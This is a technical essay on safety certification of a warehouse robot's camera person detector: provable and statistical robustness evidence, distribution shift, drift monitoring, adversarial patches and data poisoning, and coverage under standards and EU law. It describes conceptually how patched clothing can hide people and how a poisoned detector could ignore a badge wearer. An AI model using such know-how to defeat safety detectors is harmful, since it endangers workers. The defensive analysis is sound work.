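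Zheng and colleagues found that ObjectSeeker lost relatively little performance as the number of patches rose from one to three, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with that number. With ten vertical and ten horizontal lines, one patch requires 40 masked copies of each image, or 400 detector runs a second at the robot's ten images a second. Hiding two patches independently could require up to 40² = 1,600 copies per image. In the same comparison, the empirical defences PAD and NutNet performed better than the provable ones. A certifier would have to choose between a defence that did better against the attacks tried and one with a guarantee against all attacks in a narrower set.

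Newer work has focused on classifiers. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends provable defences to networks that list every kind of object in an image, and guarantees a minimum precision and recall whatever the patch shows. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports that the provable accuracy of one masking defence fell significantly as patches got larger.

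The usual proof starts from a clean image and shows that no patch can change the answer, but a robot's camera in the warehouse may see only the patched image. *MRCert* (2026) addresses this gap. If a defence can prove that no patch of the stated size would change its answer for the image it receives, then replacing the attacker's patch with whatever it covers wouldn't change the answer either. The answer must therefore be the same as for the clean image. Existing defences either can't give this guarantee for patched images or are less accurate on clean ones. A similar check for detectors would let a robot slow down whenever it couldn't prove its latest result.

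Verifiers can also be adapted to this kind of change without altering the detector. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) computes bounds for images in which an attacker may alter a limited number of pixels by any amount. These bounds cover every patch with that many pixels, but they also cover the same number of pixels scattered anywhere, so the property is harder to prove than the one the robot needs.

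### Randomized smoothing

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) obtained a guarantee for detectors of any design without retraining them. Its method, median smoothing, runs the detector on many copies of an image with random noise added and takes the median of the results. A small change to the image shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the median can't move far.

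If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*, and the image changes by at most *ε*, measured as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, the new median lies between these percentiles of the original results:

Φ(−*ε*/*σ*) and Φ(*ε*/*σ*)

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. When *ε* is half of *σ*, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. If the worker's score is above the threshold in more than 69 percent of the noisy copies, with some allowance for sampling error, the median score stays above it. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, so the robot would have to use that version in operation. Lébé and colleagues report that it needed 2,000 runs for each detection. The warehouse robot would need 20,000 a second.

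The guarantee from this kind of smoothing is too small to cover patches. A print that changes 61,440 colour values by 100 levels each moves the image a distance of about 24,800 levels. With noise that has a standard deviation of 64 levels, which is already heavy, the guarantee would extend to a distance of only about 190, even if the detector found the worker in all 2,000 copies. Extending it to cover the print would take much stronger noise, which would itself hide the worker.

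Smoothing is better suited to changes with a few parameters, such as the angle of an object. For detectors that combine several sensors, *COMMIT* (2024) divides the range of such a change into small intervals, computes a lower bound on the box's overlap for each interval, and uses the lowest as the bound for the whole range.

### What a proof would add to the safety case

Suppose the maker of the warehouse robot had a verifier that worked on its full-size detector. The maker could take 3,000 images from staged encounters, all with people between 2 and 1.25 metres away, and prove for each one that no change of up to 2 levels per colour value makes the detector miss the person. This would rule out misses caused by sensor noise within that limit in those images, so an assessor would no longer have to wonder whether the testers had happened to try only harmless noise.

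Formal proofs would not reduce the number of encounters the maker needs, because 3,000 proofs support the same figure of about 1 in 1,000 as 3,000 ordinary tests, though for a stronger property. The lenient end of PL d would still require more than 90 million encounters. At five minutes per proof, one computer would take about 850 years to verify a single image from each encounter.

Like any local proof, these would not carry over to a new scene, so they don't answer the distribution-shift objection. Proofs about changes made by a generative network that alters images go a little further. In one of the competition's benchmarks, such a network slants handwritten digits, and several tools settled all 72 cases. A maker could try the same with postures, but the proof would cover only the postures the generator can produce, and only as they appear in its images.

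Failed proofs may be more useful to the maker than successful ones. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) used verification to find where a spacecraft fault-detection system stops being robust, and suggests using the results to mark verified regions within the operating domain. The warehouse robot could slow down outside those regions. The paper also identifies data processing as a major obstacle, because it is often hard to describe formally. The robot's software also corrects and resizes each camera image before the network receives it, and a proof that starts after those steps doesn't cover errors in them.

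For now, the method is much more practical for small networks with a few meaningful inputs. In the aircraft benchmark, three tools settled all 186 cases within about two minutes each. A robot maker could use a small network to set the robot's speed from a few measured distances, and prove that the network never allows a speed too high for the robot to stop in time. The distances would have to come from a sensor that the assessor already trusts.

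## Whether describing the operating domain deals with distribution shift

Neither a proof about one photograph nor a test result carries over to the next warehouse. The documents' remedy for distribution shift is for the developer to describe the domain by attributes, collect data that cover it, test enough cases to support the required failure rate, and watch for changes once the robot is at work. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lets developers define the domain by either a set of inputs or a profile of real-world usage. It also counts limits of place and time, and the division of responsibilities between the system and its users, as part of the domain.

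### Covering the combinations

If the maker of the warehouse robot describes the domain by 5 lighting levels, 6 postures, 8 kinds of clothing, 5 distances and 4 degrees of occlusion, there are 4,800 combinations. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 for each combination separately would take 14.4 million encounters, or about 79 years at the robot's 500 a day.

Pairwise coverage, the target at the middle level of TR 5469's Annex C, takes at least 48 test cases, one for each pairing of the 8 kinds of clothing with the 6 postures. Each case contains only 10 combinations of three values, so 48 cases cover at most 480 of the 1,682 possible combinations and miss more than 70 percent. Covering all the three-value combinations would take at least 240 cases, and covering every combination of four values would take at least 1,200.

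Some of these attributes clearly belong on the list. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested eight detectors on pedestrians and found that occlusion consistently raised their miss rates. Attributes that nobody lists are a harder problem. Suppose the maker never thinks about what people carry, and everyone in the staged encounters has empty hands. The maker can then truthfully report full coverage of all 4,800 combinations, but that figure doesn't show how well the detector handles a worker with a ladder on one shoulder.

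Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch consider it practically impossible to determine every relevant property of the world a car drives in. They suggest using the description of the operating domain to plan where and when to record, and relying on real recordings to capture details that nobody specified. For example, if 1 percent of real encounters involve a ladder, 300 independent recordings from working warehouses have a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Staged or simulated encounters include a ladder only if somebody adds one. But random recording doesn't help much with conditions that occur once in 100,000 encounters, and a safety function has to handle those too.

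### What a run without failures guarantees

Several figures in the previous sections come from a simple rule. If a detector misses a share *p* of people, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ. This falls below 5 percent when *np* exceeds the natural logarithm of 20, which is about 3. A tester who sees no failures can therefore claim, with 95 percent confidence, that

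*p* ≤ 3/*n*

With 300,000 tests, the bound is 0.00001, or 1 miss in 100,000. At 500 encounters a day, the robot would miss someone at most about once every 200 days.

As with any test result, the bound weakens if some encounters in use are of an untested kind. Suppose these make up one in a thousand, and a cautious assessor assumes that the detector may miss everyone in them. The guaranteed bound becomes

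0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.001

That is a hundred times worse and allows a miss every other day. Even 300 million tests of the old kind would leave the figure at about 0.001.

Clause 10.2.5 of the Bureau of Indian Standards edition sets the condition that test data be "sufficiently similar" to production data, but gives no measure of similarity. The arithmetic suggests using the share of encounters that are of untested kinds. To keep the bound from more than doubling, the maker would have to show that this share is no more than 1 in 100,000. That would take another 300,000 encounters, this time in real use, with someone checking each for anything new, which would take one robot 600 days.

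The same clause suggests making rare but harmful events more frequent in the data, in proportion to their risk. This is a good way to find failures, but it makes the test data less like the data encountered in use. The maker would have to reweight the results to real frequencies before reporting a miss rate.

A change in the mix of familiar cases is much easier to handle. If no group becomes more than *r* times as common as in the test, the overall miss rate can rise at most *r*-fold. If 30 percent of people in a warehouse crouch, instead of 1 percent in the test, the guaranteed upper bound on the miss rate rises from 0.00001 to 0.0003. The National Academies propose a similar approach for research, using public datasets that divide a task into scenarios and include the severity of possible harm in each. Developers would have to keep the risk tolerable across a range of possible mixes. The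 Academies warn that a single network built to withstand every mix may be very conservative, which in a warehouse could mean constant needless stops.

### Data drift and concept drift

A description of the operating domain that is accurate at delivery can be wrong a year later. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition uses "data drift" for a change in the inputs that makes a network perform worse, such as a change of season or a replacement sensor that behaves slightly differently. It also uses the term for mistakes made at the start, such as leaving important examples out of the training data. A developer can correct those mistakes by improving the data and retraining.

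Concept drift is a change in the correct answer for a given input. In TR 5469's example, a model uses distance measurements to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. Someone then increases the machine's speed, and the old safe distance is no longer safe. (The text defines concept drift as accompanied by a change in the inputs, but its own example has none.)

The warehouse robot could have this problem too. Suppose the operator raises its speed from 1.5 to 2 metres per second. With the same reaction time and braking, its stopping distance grows from 1.2 to 1.93 metres. It still looks for people within 2 metres, but it now moves 20 centimetres between images. If a worker first comes into range at exactly 2 metres, a single missed detection now leads to a collision, whereas before it took six in a row. The images would look much the same as before, so a monitor that examines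 only the images would be unlikely to detect the change.

TR 5469 names several ways to detect drift, including the early drift detection method, which tracks a model's error rate. This method suits a model whose answers are later checked, and for the robot that again requires a second sensor or a human reviewer. The usual correction for drift is to retrain the network on selected or reweighted data. According to TR 5469, retraining raises further safety questions, such as when it is safe to update a machine and how to notice that an update has failed. The statistical evidence must also be collected again, because the 300,000 successful tests were run on the old network.

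### Synthetic corruptions and real changes

Makers can't photograph every condition, so they are tempted to create the missing ones with software. The results, called synthetic corruptions, typically include noise, blur, and artificial fog or snow. Software can turn a small set of photographs into a much larger set of test images. *GramLoop* (2026) tests its method on both synthetic and natural shifts. Its synthetic benchmark applies fifteen corruptions at five strengths to 5,000 ordinary photographs, producing 375,000 test images, while the benchmark of natural shifts for detectors has 6,782 images from six domains.

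Researchers have questioned for some time whether robustness to synthetic changes in images predicts robustness to natural ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared many image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Because a generally better network tends to do better on all images, the paper tested whether each network did better on shifted images than its accuracy on ordinary images would predict.

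Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested segmentation networks, which label every pixel of an image, on street scenes with synthetic corruptions and on photographs taken in real fog, snow, rain and darkness. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores agreed across networks, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

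| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are, overall, a reliable proxy for comparing networks. But a robot maker also needs to know how often a network will fail in real conditions, which the correlation doesn't show. The correlation would be perfect even if every network failed ten times as often in real fog as in artificial fog, provided the networks kept the same order and relative spacing. The individual results are also discouraging, because artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. The weak result for brightness may partly reflect the choice of test, because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter,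 not darker. Even so, darkening images by multiplying every pixel by 0.7 would not reproduce the shadows, glare and sensor noise of a night shift.

The National Academies suggest using generative networks to learn what changes like these look like. Some evidence indicates that more realistic synthetic images help in training. *CNS-Bench* (2025) fine-tuned a classifier on an equal mix of generated and real photographs, which improved its results on a shifted set of real photographs without a significant loss on ordinary ones.

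*Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for training networks to work in places not covered by their training data, and finds that few of these methods address detectors. More varied training data cover a wider range of conditions, but a new site may still fall outside that range. Training the network to ignore differences between sites has brought only limited gains when applied to whole images, perhaps because the background takes up much more of the image than the people and objects do.

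### Pedestrian detectors in a new place

*Pedestrian Detection* (2022) measured how well detectors perform outside the dataset they were trained on. It trained each design once on CityPersons, a varied collection of street scenes, and once on Caltech, a driving dataset with fewer than one person per image on average, then tested both versions on CityPersons. The figures are miss rates averaged over a range of thresholds, for people who are neither very small nor heavily hidden.

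| Detector | Trained on CityPersons | Trained on Caltech |
|---|---|---|
| BGCNet, designed for pedestrians | 8.8% | 41.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, general-purpose | 16.4% | 40.8% |
| Cascade R-CNN, general-purpose | 11.2% | 36.5% |

BGCNet missed nearly five times as many people when it had trained elsewhere. A maker who looked only at the results on familiar data would have chosen it because it far outperformed Faster R-CNN, but it did no better than Faster R-CNN in the new place. *SULAND v2* (2026) reports a similar change of ranking among landmine detectors and finds that using larger networks does not consistently help.

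More varied training data helped a great deal. Cascade R-CNN, trained first on a broad collection of web and surveillance images and then on street scenes from many European cities, missed 9.7 percent of people on CityPersons without having trained on any of its images. It missed 11.2 percent when trained on CityPersons itself. So detection doesn't always get worse in a new place. But the number of training images is not enough to predict how well a detector will do on other datasets. *Descriptor* (2026) compares datasets by training the same small detector on each, and the detector trained on one of the largest did poorly on the others.

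Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* that performance dropped most sharply when a detector trained in one narrow setting was tested on varied everyday scenes. The drops persisted after they accounted for differences in how datasets name objects. The warehouse robot's maker should therefore train on broad data, even though the robot will only work indoors. The maker still cannot predict the miss rate in the next warehouse from these findings. CityPersons and the European street scenes look much alike, with similar cameras in similar positions, yet Cascade R-CNN missed 17.4 percent of people in the European scenes after training on CityPersons, compared with 6.9 percent after training on images from the European collection.

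### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can list every condition in advance, the robot might at least be able to detect when it encounters a new one. Researchers usually study this with unfamiliar objects. They train a detector on a fixed set of classes, run it on images of other things, and check whether a monitor can identify which of the detector's boxes contain something outside those classes. For example, a detector that was never trained on giraffes may label one as a horse with 96 percent confidence.

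*Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (Lee, Park and Kang, 2026) describes a monitor of this kind, which compares the network's internal description of a box with those of familiar objects. Small boxes look less typical than large ones even when they contain familiar things, so the monitor compares each box only with others of similar size and treats boxes cut off by the image edge separately. In a constructed example, this raised the quality of the ranking from 71 to 92, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

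On the standard benchmark, the monitor scored between 91.5 and 97.5, the best result among methods that don't consult another large model. The score is the percent chance that the monitor ranks a random familiar box as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Despite these scores, when Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that 95 percent of familiar boxes pass, the monitor still accepted 22.0 percent of unfamiliar boxes in one test and 41.1 percent in another. At that threshold it also rejects 5 percent of familiar boxes, which would mean about 25 needless alarms a day for the robot, even if the monitor checked each person only once.

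The method's mathematical guarantee covers only false alarms. If the familiar boxes seen in use are statistically interchangeable with the reference boxes, the monitor rejects no more than the chosen share of them. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar boxes the monitor accepts, which is the number that matters for safety.

A more basic difficulty for a person detector is that these monitors check only the boxes it draws, and a missed person has no box. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one set of unfamiliar images from the standard benchmark, a common detector drew no box in 59 percent of the images. The usual scores leave those images out. If a detector misses 60 of 100 unfamiliar objects and the monitor flags 78 percent of the other 40, the monitor has flagged only 31 of the 100, but its score is based on the 40. The paper also reports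 finding people in images that were supposed to contain only things the detector had never learned, although "person" was one of its classes. It introduces a cleaner benchmark that counts missed objects. On this benchmark, detectors miss very different objects more often than objects that resemble familiar ones, but they more easily mistake the similar objects for something known.

A monitor that assesses the whole image does not depend on the detector producing a box. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) proposes one that detects departures from normal viewing conditions. Its main test uses synthetic corruptions that differ from the alterations used in training. Such a monitor could plausibly detect a dirty lens or a failed lamp, and the robot could then slow down or stop. It is much less suited to detecting a worker in an unusual posture under good lighting, because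 the image as a whole looks normal.

### The warehouse as a controlled place

Much of this evidence comes from streets and web photographs. Supporters of certification can fairly reply that warehouse conditions are different, and that the operator can enforce the domain instead of just describing it. If light sensors stop the robot whenever the lighting is outside two approved levels, and everyone must wear one of two uniforms, the 4,800 combinations shrink to 480. Covering every pair of values then takes at least 30 test cases, down from at least 48.

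The reply also changes the statistics, because a maker can test the detector in the building where it will work. The detector could run for some months beside a certified sensor that controls the protective stop, while staff examine each case in which only one of the two found a person. At 500 encounters a day, one robot would collect 3,000 encounters with real workers in their usual clothes in six days. The test conditions would almost by definition match the conditions of use, at least until something in the building changed.

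The published evidence is weaker than the argument. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) is a useful model of site-specific testing. It adapted existing detectors to a single industrial crane workspace, labelled data from that workspace and reported the results by distance to find the range in which detection is feasible. But the sensor was a lidar mounted overhead, so the results don't carry over to a camera on a robot, and success at one site doesn't show that the site will stay the same.

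Site datasets can also be very small. *Privacy-Preserving Computer Vision for Industry* (2025) includes one from a working warehouse with automated trucks, collected to study privacy rather than to support a safety claim. It has 1,800 images, as many as the warehouse robot takes in three minutes. An existing detector drew the boxes and people then checked them. This saves a lot of work, but a reviewer who sees an image with no boxes may overlook the same half-hidden worker that the detector missed. A maker who used this method for safety evidence would risk not counting the most dangerous misses.

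An operator has the most control over things that a sensor can measure or a gate can stop. The operator can switch on more lamps, but can't forbid people to kneel at a low shelf or step out from behind a pallet. The reply is still a good one for the warehouse robot, because it removes many of the likely causes of shift and makes the others easier to study. But nobody has shown that it reduces the share of untested encounters to the few in a million that PL d would allow.

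### Weighting robustness by use

A maker with good site data could do more with them than count misses. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine two kinds of evidence that developers usually report separately, how often each kind of input occurs and how robust the network is around it. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate the overall chance of an error as

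*λ* = Σ *Opᵢ* · *λᵢ*

where *Opᵢ* is the share of inputs in use that fall into cell *i*, and *λᵢ* is the chance that the network is wrong about a random input from that cell. The shares together form the operational profile. An invented example shows how the formula works for the robot, with three broad groups instead of millions of cells.

| Group | Share of encounters | Chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
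| Standing or walking | 70% | 0.01% |
| Crouching | 25% | 0.2% |
| Kneeling behind a shelf | 5% | 2% |

The overall miss rate is 0.157 percent, and the smallest group accounts for nearly two-thirds of the misses. If kneeling rises to 20 percent of encounters and standing falls to 55 percent, the miss rate increases to about 0.46 percent. The maker can calculate this from a new count of postures without testing the network again, so the method is a practical way to handle the simpler kind of data drift.

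Dong and colleagues demonstrated it on a public challenge from Siemens Mobility, which resembles the problem of points in a plane that Braband and Schäbe set. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They divided a square into 250 × 250 cells, each narrower than the smallest distance between two points from different groups, so that each cell should belong to only one group.
2. They estimated how often points fall into each cell by smoothing the density of the points already collected.
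3. They drew random points in each cell and counted how many the network got wrong.
4. They multiplied the two figures for each cell, added up the results and calculated how uncertain the total was.

The estimated error rate was 0.49 percent, although the network had misclassified 1.8 percent of its test points. Dong and colleagues attribute such differences to the network's robustness. Another possible cause is the treatment of empty cells, which contain no collected points and so have no known correct answer. The method takes the network's own majority answer in these cells as correct, so a network that is consistently wrong in an empty cell is counted as right. In the warehouse, an empty cell would represent a worker in a posture that nobody had photographed, so the estimate could miss errors caused by distribution shift.

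Dong and colleagues give an upper confidence limit of 0.4899 percent, barely above the estimate. This follows from their formula only if the column labeled variance actually holds the standard deviation. If it holds the variance, the limit should be about 0.88 percent.

Images have too many pixels to divide all possible images into cells, so Dong and colleagues use a second network to compress each image into 8 or 16 numbers. They estimate the profile from those numbers and test robustness around a random selection of the collected images. They applied this method to a detector for an underwater robot in simulation and to one that recognises traffic signs on a real ground vehicle. This version has no empty cells because it samples only around images already collected, which leaves unfamiliar conditions out of the calculation.

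The method also assumes that the collected data represent real use. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this "may not hold in practice", since developers usually balance their training data across categories and may not yet know the real profile. A maker could better meet the assumption by recording at random in the customer's warehouse and keeping those recordings separate from the training set. Even so, if someone later walks in with a ladder for the first time, the formula has no cell for it, and the missing term is again the one that determines the bound.

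## Whether deliberate attack falls within these documents

Each of the four documents sets the boundary between safety and security in a different place, and that boundary determines whether a detector needs any evidence about adversarial patches.

| Document | What it covers | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Conditions that change "naturally or adversarially" | Its normative references include no security standard |
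| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Malicious inputs, but not the control of malevolent action | IT security standards, for attacks on software only |
| UL 4600 | Physical attacks, malicious physical acts, foreseeable misuse and abuse | A security plan |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI errors and insufficiencies; the scope clause does not mention attacks | ISO/TS 5083, for automated driving |

In ISO/IEC's text, the sentence about adversarial change contains no "shall", so a maker who proves only that the detector withstands dimming can still conform.

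UL 4600 goes further. Its scope clause expressly includes physical attacks, with damage to a sensor as the example, although it leaves the details of information security to others, beyond a general requirement for a security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. Spraying paint on the warehouse robot's camera is clearly in scope. Wearing a patched vest to fool the robot damages nothing, but it is still a malicious physical act, and the standard also lists misleading sensor data. A developer would find it hard to justify leaving patches out of the safety case. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey, is therefore too sweeping when it counts UL 4600 among standards that "do not entail an attacker".

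ISO's scope clause for ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. An adversarial patch would fit this scope well, with the patched vest as the triggering condition. The clause doesn't limit triggering conditions to accidents, so a car maker could include patches, but it doesn't require this. Hawkins's worked example tests the network on badly damaged road signs, which would cover a sign bent by vandals but not one with a sticker computed to fool the network.

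The table of related publications in ISO's introduction lists no dedicated security standard. It does list ISO/TS 5083, on automated driving. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) gives the title of that document's Annex B as "Safety and cybersecurity for AI". ISO describes the annex as an application of ISO/PAS 8800, so a developer who turns to it for requirements on attacks may end up back at ISO/PAS 8800.

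The main security standard for cars is ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021). It sets out a process that includes analysing threats, defining security requirements and responding to incidents, but it prescribes no particular technology. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports the criticism that the standard remains abstract. A car maker could follow both it and ISO/PAS 8800 and still have no adversarial patch test with a pass mark.

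### Two kinds of malicious input

Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 covers attacks in the most detail. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition distinguishes inputs that disrupt the software from inputs that make a model compute the wrong answer while the software runs normally. In a buffer overflow, an example of the first kind, an attacker sends more data than a program has reserved memory for, and the excess can overwrite other data or let the attacker run code. A vest with an adversarial patch is an example of the second kind.

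For attacks on software, the clause refers developers to standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security management and ISA/IEC 62443 for industrial control systems. For inputs that fool a model, best practice and the existing standards for non-AI systems "are not sufficient", and the clause names no standard that would be. According to the clause, practical attacks seem "very likely" because the same attack often works on several networks.

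According to a note in the clause, TR 5469 covers achieving functional safety even when an AI-specific security threat is present, but not controlling malevolent action that arises from a cybersecurity threat. The most natural reading is that functional safety includes keeping the robot safe when a patch gets into the warehouse, while keeping patches out is someone else's responsibility. The rest of the clause describes attacks with physical stickers and reviews defences against them. This is hard to reconcile with reading the note as a reason to ignore patches altogether, though a maker could cite it that way.

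Under the clause, the developer decides how much protection to provide after evaluating how an attack would affect safety. That effect depends on the camera, how the image is processed before it reaches the network, and the rest of the machine. A patch has little effect if an ultrasonic sensor already stops the robot for anything in its path, but it can lead to a collision if the robot relies on the camera network alone.

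Clause 8.5 also covers model poisoning, in which an attacker inserts malicious data during training. Someone could add images that teach the detector to ignore anyone wearing a certain badge. Tests in which nobody wears the badge, including noise and blur tests, would not reveal this. TR 5469's main remedy for the data is to review how credible its sources are and how the developers collected it.

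TS 22440, the successor to TR 5469, may do little to settle whether deliberate attack is covered. BSI says the draft with application examples gives "general considerations" on how security threats can affect safety, which suggests discussion more than a test.

### When the victim is also the attacker

According to clause 8.5.3, omitting protection is sometimes appropriate if the only possible victims are also the possible attackers. The reasoning is plausible for a hobbyist who builds a robot, uses it alone in a locked garage and prints a patch to test on it. Nobody else can get hurt, and the hobbyist can take the patch off.

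The passage refers to all *possible* victims, so the developer has to consider everyone who could be harmed, not just the person in one incident. It therefore doesn't extend to a warehouse worker who wears a patch on purpose, though it may seem to at first.

| Situation | Who chose the patch | Who could get hurt |
|---|---|---|
| A worker wears a patched vest as a dare | The worker | The worker, and anyone hit by a crate that falls in the collision |
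| A colleague borrows the vest the next day | The first worker | The colleague |
| A prankster sticks a print on someone's back | The prankster | The person with the print |
| A visitor wears a shirt bought for its striking pattern | The shirt's designer | The visitor |

In the last three cases the victim didn't attack anything and may not know that the pattern matters. The second case can happen in any warehouse with a shared coat rack, so the condition in clause 8.5.3 is not met there. Excluding the worker in the first case would also be odd, because machinery safety engineers already treat deliberately defeating a safeguard, such as by taping down a guard switch, as foreseeable misuse.

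### Whether resilience to attack contradicts safety

Another note in clause 8.5 describes the properties that give resilience to adversarial attacks as "contradictory to those that ensure functional safety properties". The note gives no evidence for this and leaves the matter to "a higher level of system suitability considerations". Taken literally, it would mean a maker has to choose between a detector that resists adversarial patches and one that is safe.

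Research supports a weaker claim, that resilience can reduce ordinary performance. Lébé and colleagues' detector lost 22 points of average precision on a varied dataset but only 3 on street scenes, and DetectorGuard reduced performance by less than 1 percent. The loss thus depends heavily on the method and the task, which it would not if the two aims were contradictory.

Even a small cost can matter, because almost everyone the robot meets is wearing ordinary clothes. Let *m* be a detector's miss rate for people in ordinary clothes and *q* its miss rate for people in an adversarial outfit. If a share *a* of encounters involve the outfit, the overall miss rate is

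(1 − *a*) · *m* + *a* · *q*

Suppose an ordinary detector has *m* = 0.1 percent and an adversarially trained one has *m* = 0.2 percent. Suppose also that *q* is 96.09 and 64.84 percent respectively, the shares of images in which Zhang and colleagues found that detectors missed a person wearing an outfit designed to defeat several defences, and that these shares hold for whole encounters. The trained detector then misses fewer people overall only if more than about 1 encounter in 310 involves the outfit. At 500 encounters a day, that is eight encounters with the outfit every five days. In a warehouse where nobody wears such clothes, the trained detector would miss twice as many people.

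Resisting attack conflicts more directly with safety when the attacker wants the robot to stop. Someone could hold up the work by taping life-size photographs of people to the shelves. A maker could make this harder by raising the detector's threshold, but the detector would then miss more real people, so the note is right about this kind of attack.

The note is much less convincing for patches that hide people, since resisting those is itself a safety property. Annex C of TR 5469 lists adversarial training and adversarial example tests among its measures for robustness. The note would be more accurate if it stated only that the two sets of properties *can* conflict.

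### Whether a patch belongs in a failure rate

Many safety engineers would exclude patches from a failure-rate claim. A rate such as PL d's one dangerous failure in a million hours describes events that happen with some regularity, such as relays sticking, whereas attackers choose when to act and learn from what works. A warehouse might see no patches for ten years and then fifty in a week, after someone posts a printable pattern online. Nobody could have predicted this from past incidents. Similarly, engineers leave the chance that someone cuts the brake cables out of their brake reliability calculations. They leave it to security specialists, who ask who might attack, what access they have and how to stop them.

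The arithmetic supports this position. Suppose one worker wears an effective outfit for a single shift, and the detector misses them in all 20 of their encounters with the robot. At the lenient end of PL d, the robot may miss someone about once in 31 million encounters, so those 20 misses are as many as the target allows in 620 million encounters, or about 3,400 years. Judging whether the robot meets its target would then depend almost entirely on guessing how one person will behave.

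The reply is that the robot hits the person whether or not someone caused the failure deliberately. Security specialists can help only if they have a way to deal with such attacks, and the usual IT measures don't apply. A firewall won't stop someone from wearing a vest printed with an adversarial patch, and a check for tampering finds nothing wrong because the robot's software has not changed. Clause 8.5 of TR 5469 makes much the same point when it describes existing standards as insufficient for inputs that fool a model. If the safety team leaves adversarial patches to the security team, and the security team works from those standards, perhaps neither team will examine the patches.

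Each side is right about a different claim. The maker can reasonably leave attacks out of the failure rate if it says so, but the safety case has to cover them because its top claim is that the robot stops before it hits anyone in its path. The maker needs a separate sub-claim for attacks, for example that no patch within a stated set causes a collision, and has to support it with a test that has a pass mark or a second sensor that the patches don't affect. Checks at the door would be weaker evidence because a guard can't tell by looking whether a colourful shirt fools a network.

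### What EU law adds

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its robustness provisions cover errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Adversarial examples come under its cybersecurity provisions, which require the developer to take measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model err. Such inputs clearly include adversarial patches.

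Article 15 will not apply directly to the warehouse robot, however. An EU regulation published in July 2026 amends both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026) and has been in force since 27 July (Cooley, *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). It exempts products covered by the Machinery Regulation from direct application of the AI Act (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). The European Commission can instead add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI under the Machinery Regulation. The dates for high-risk AI in the table come from the Council of the EU's announcement.

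| Rules | Apply from | Relevance to the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Direct |
| AI Act rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 | None, since the detector is part of a machine |
| AI Act rules for high-risk AI embedded in products | 2 August 2028 | Not direct, because of the exemption |
| Further AI requirements under the Machinery Regulation | Depends on the Commission | Direct, once they apply |

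The Machinery Regulation treats at least some attacks as part of machine safety, regardless of what a voluntary standard leaves out. Section 1.2.1 of its Annex III requires control systems to withstand external influences, where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. These include reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that lead to a hazardous situation. A prankster who sticks a print on a colleague's back could well fall under this wording. A worker who fools the robot with their own vest is less obviously a "third party", although the maker must also consider foreseeable misuse.

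The duty to involve a notified body doesn't depend on whether anyone might attack the component. A maker who avoids that duty by arguing that a frozen network doesn't evolve would still have to meet section 1.2.1.

### Whether any of the four gives a presumption of conformity

Conforming to a standard creates a legal presumption only if the standard is harmonised, meaning that one of the EU's recognised standards bodies has adopted it as a European standard at the Commission's request. The Commission must also have published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal. None of the four documents, as published, is a harmonised standard. UL 4600 is an American standard, TR 5469 has no requirements to conform to, and ISO/PAS 8800 is an international specification for cars.

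ISO/IEC 24029-2 comes closest. According to its foreword, ISO/IEC prepared it in collaboration with the European committee on AI, under an agreement between the international and European bodies. That collaboration makes European adoption easier but has no legal effect by itself. Even if a European edition gained harmonised status, the presumption of conformity would extend only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and proving that a network is robust to changes in brightness does not show that it can withstand adversarial patches.

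The Commission's 2023 request for standards to support the AI Act lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items, as Article 15 does. A future European robustness standard could therefore cover sensor noise and bad lighting but leave adversarial patches to the cybersecurity standard. A manufacturer would have to check both standards before assuming that either covers a vest with such a patch on it.

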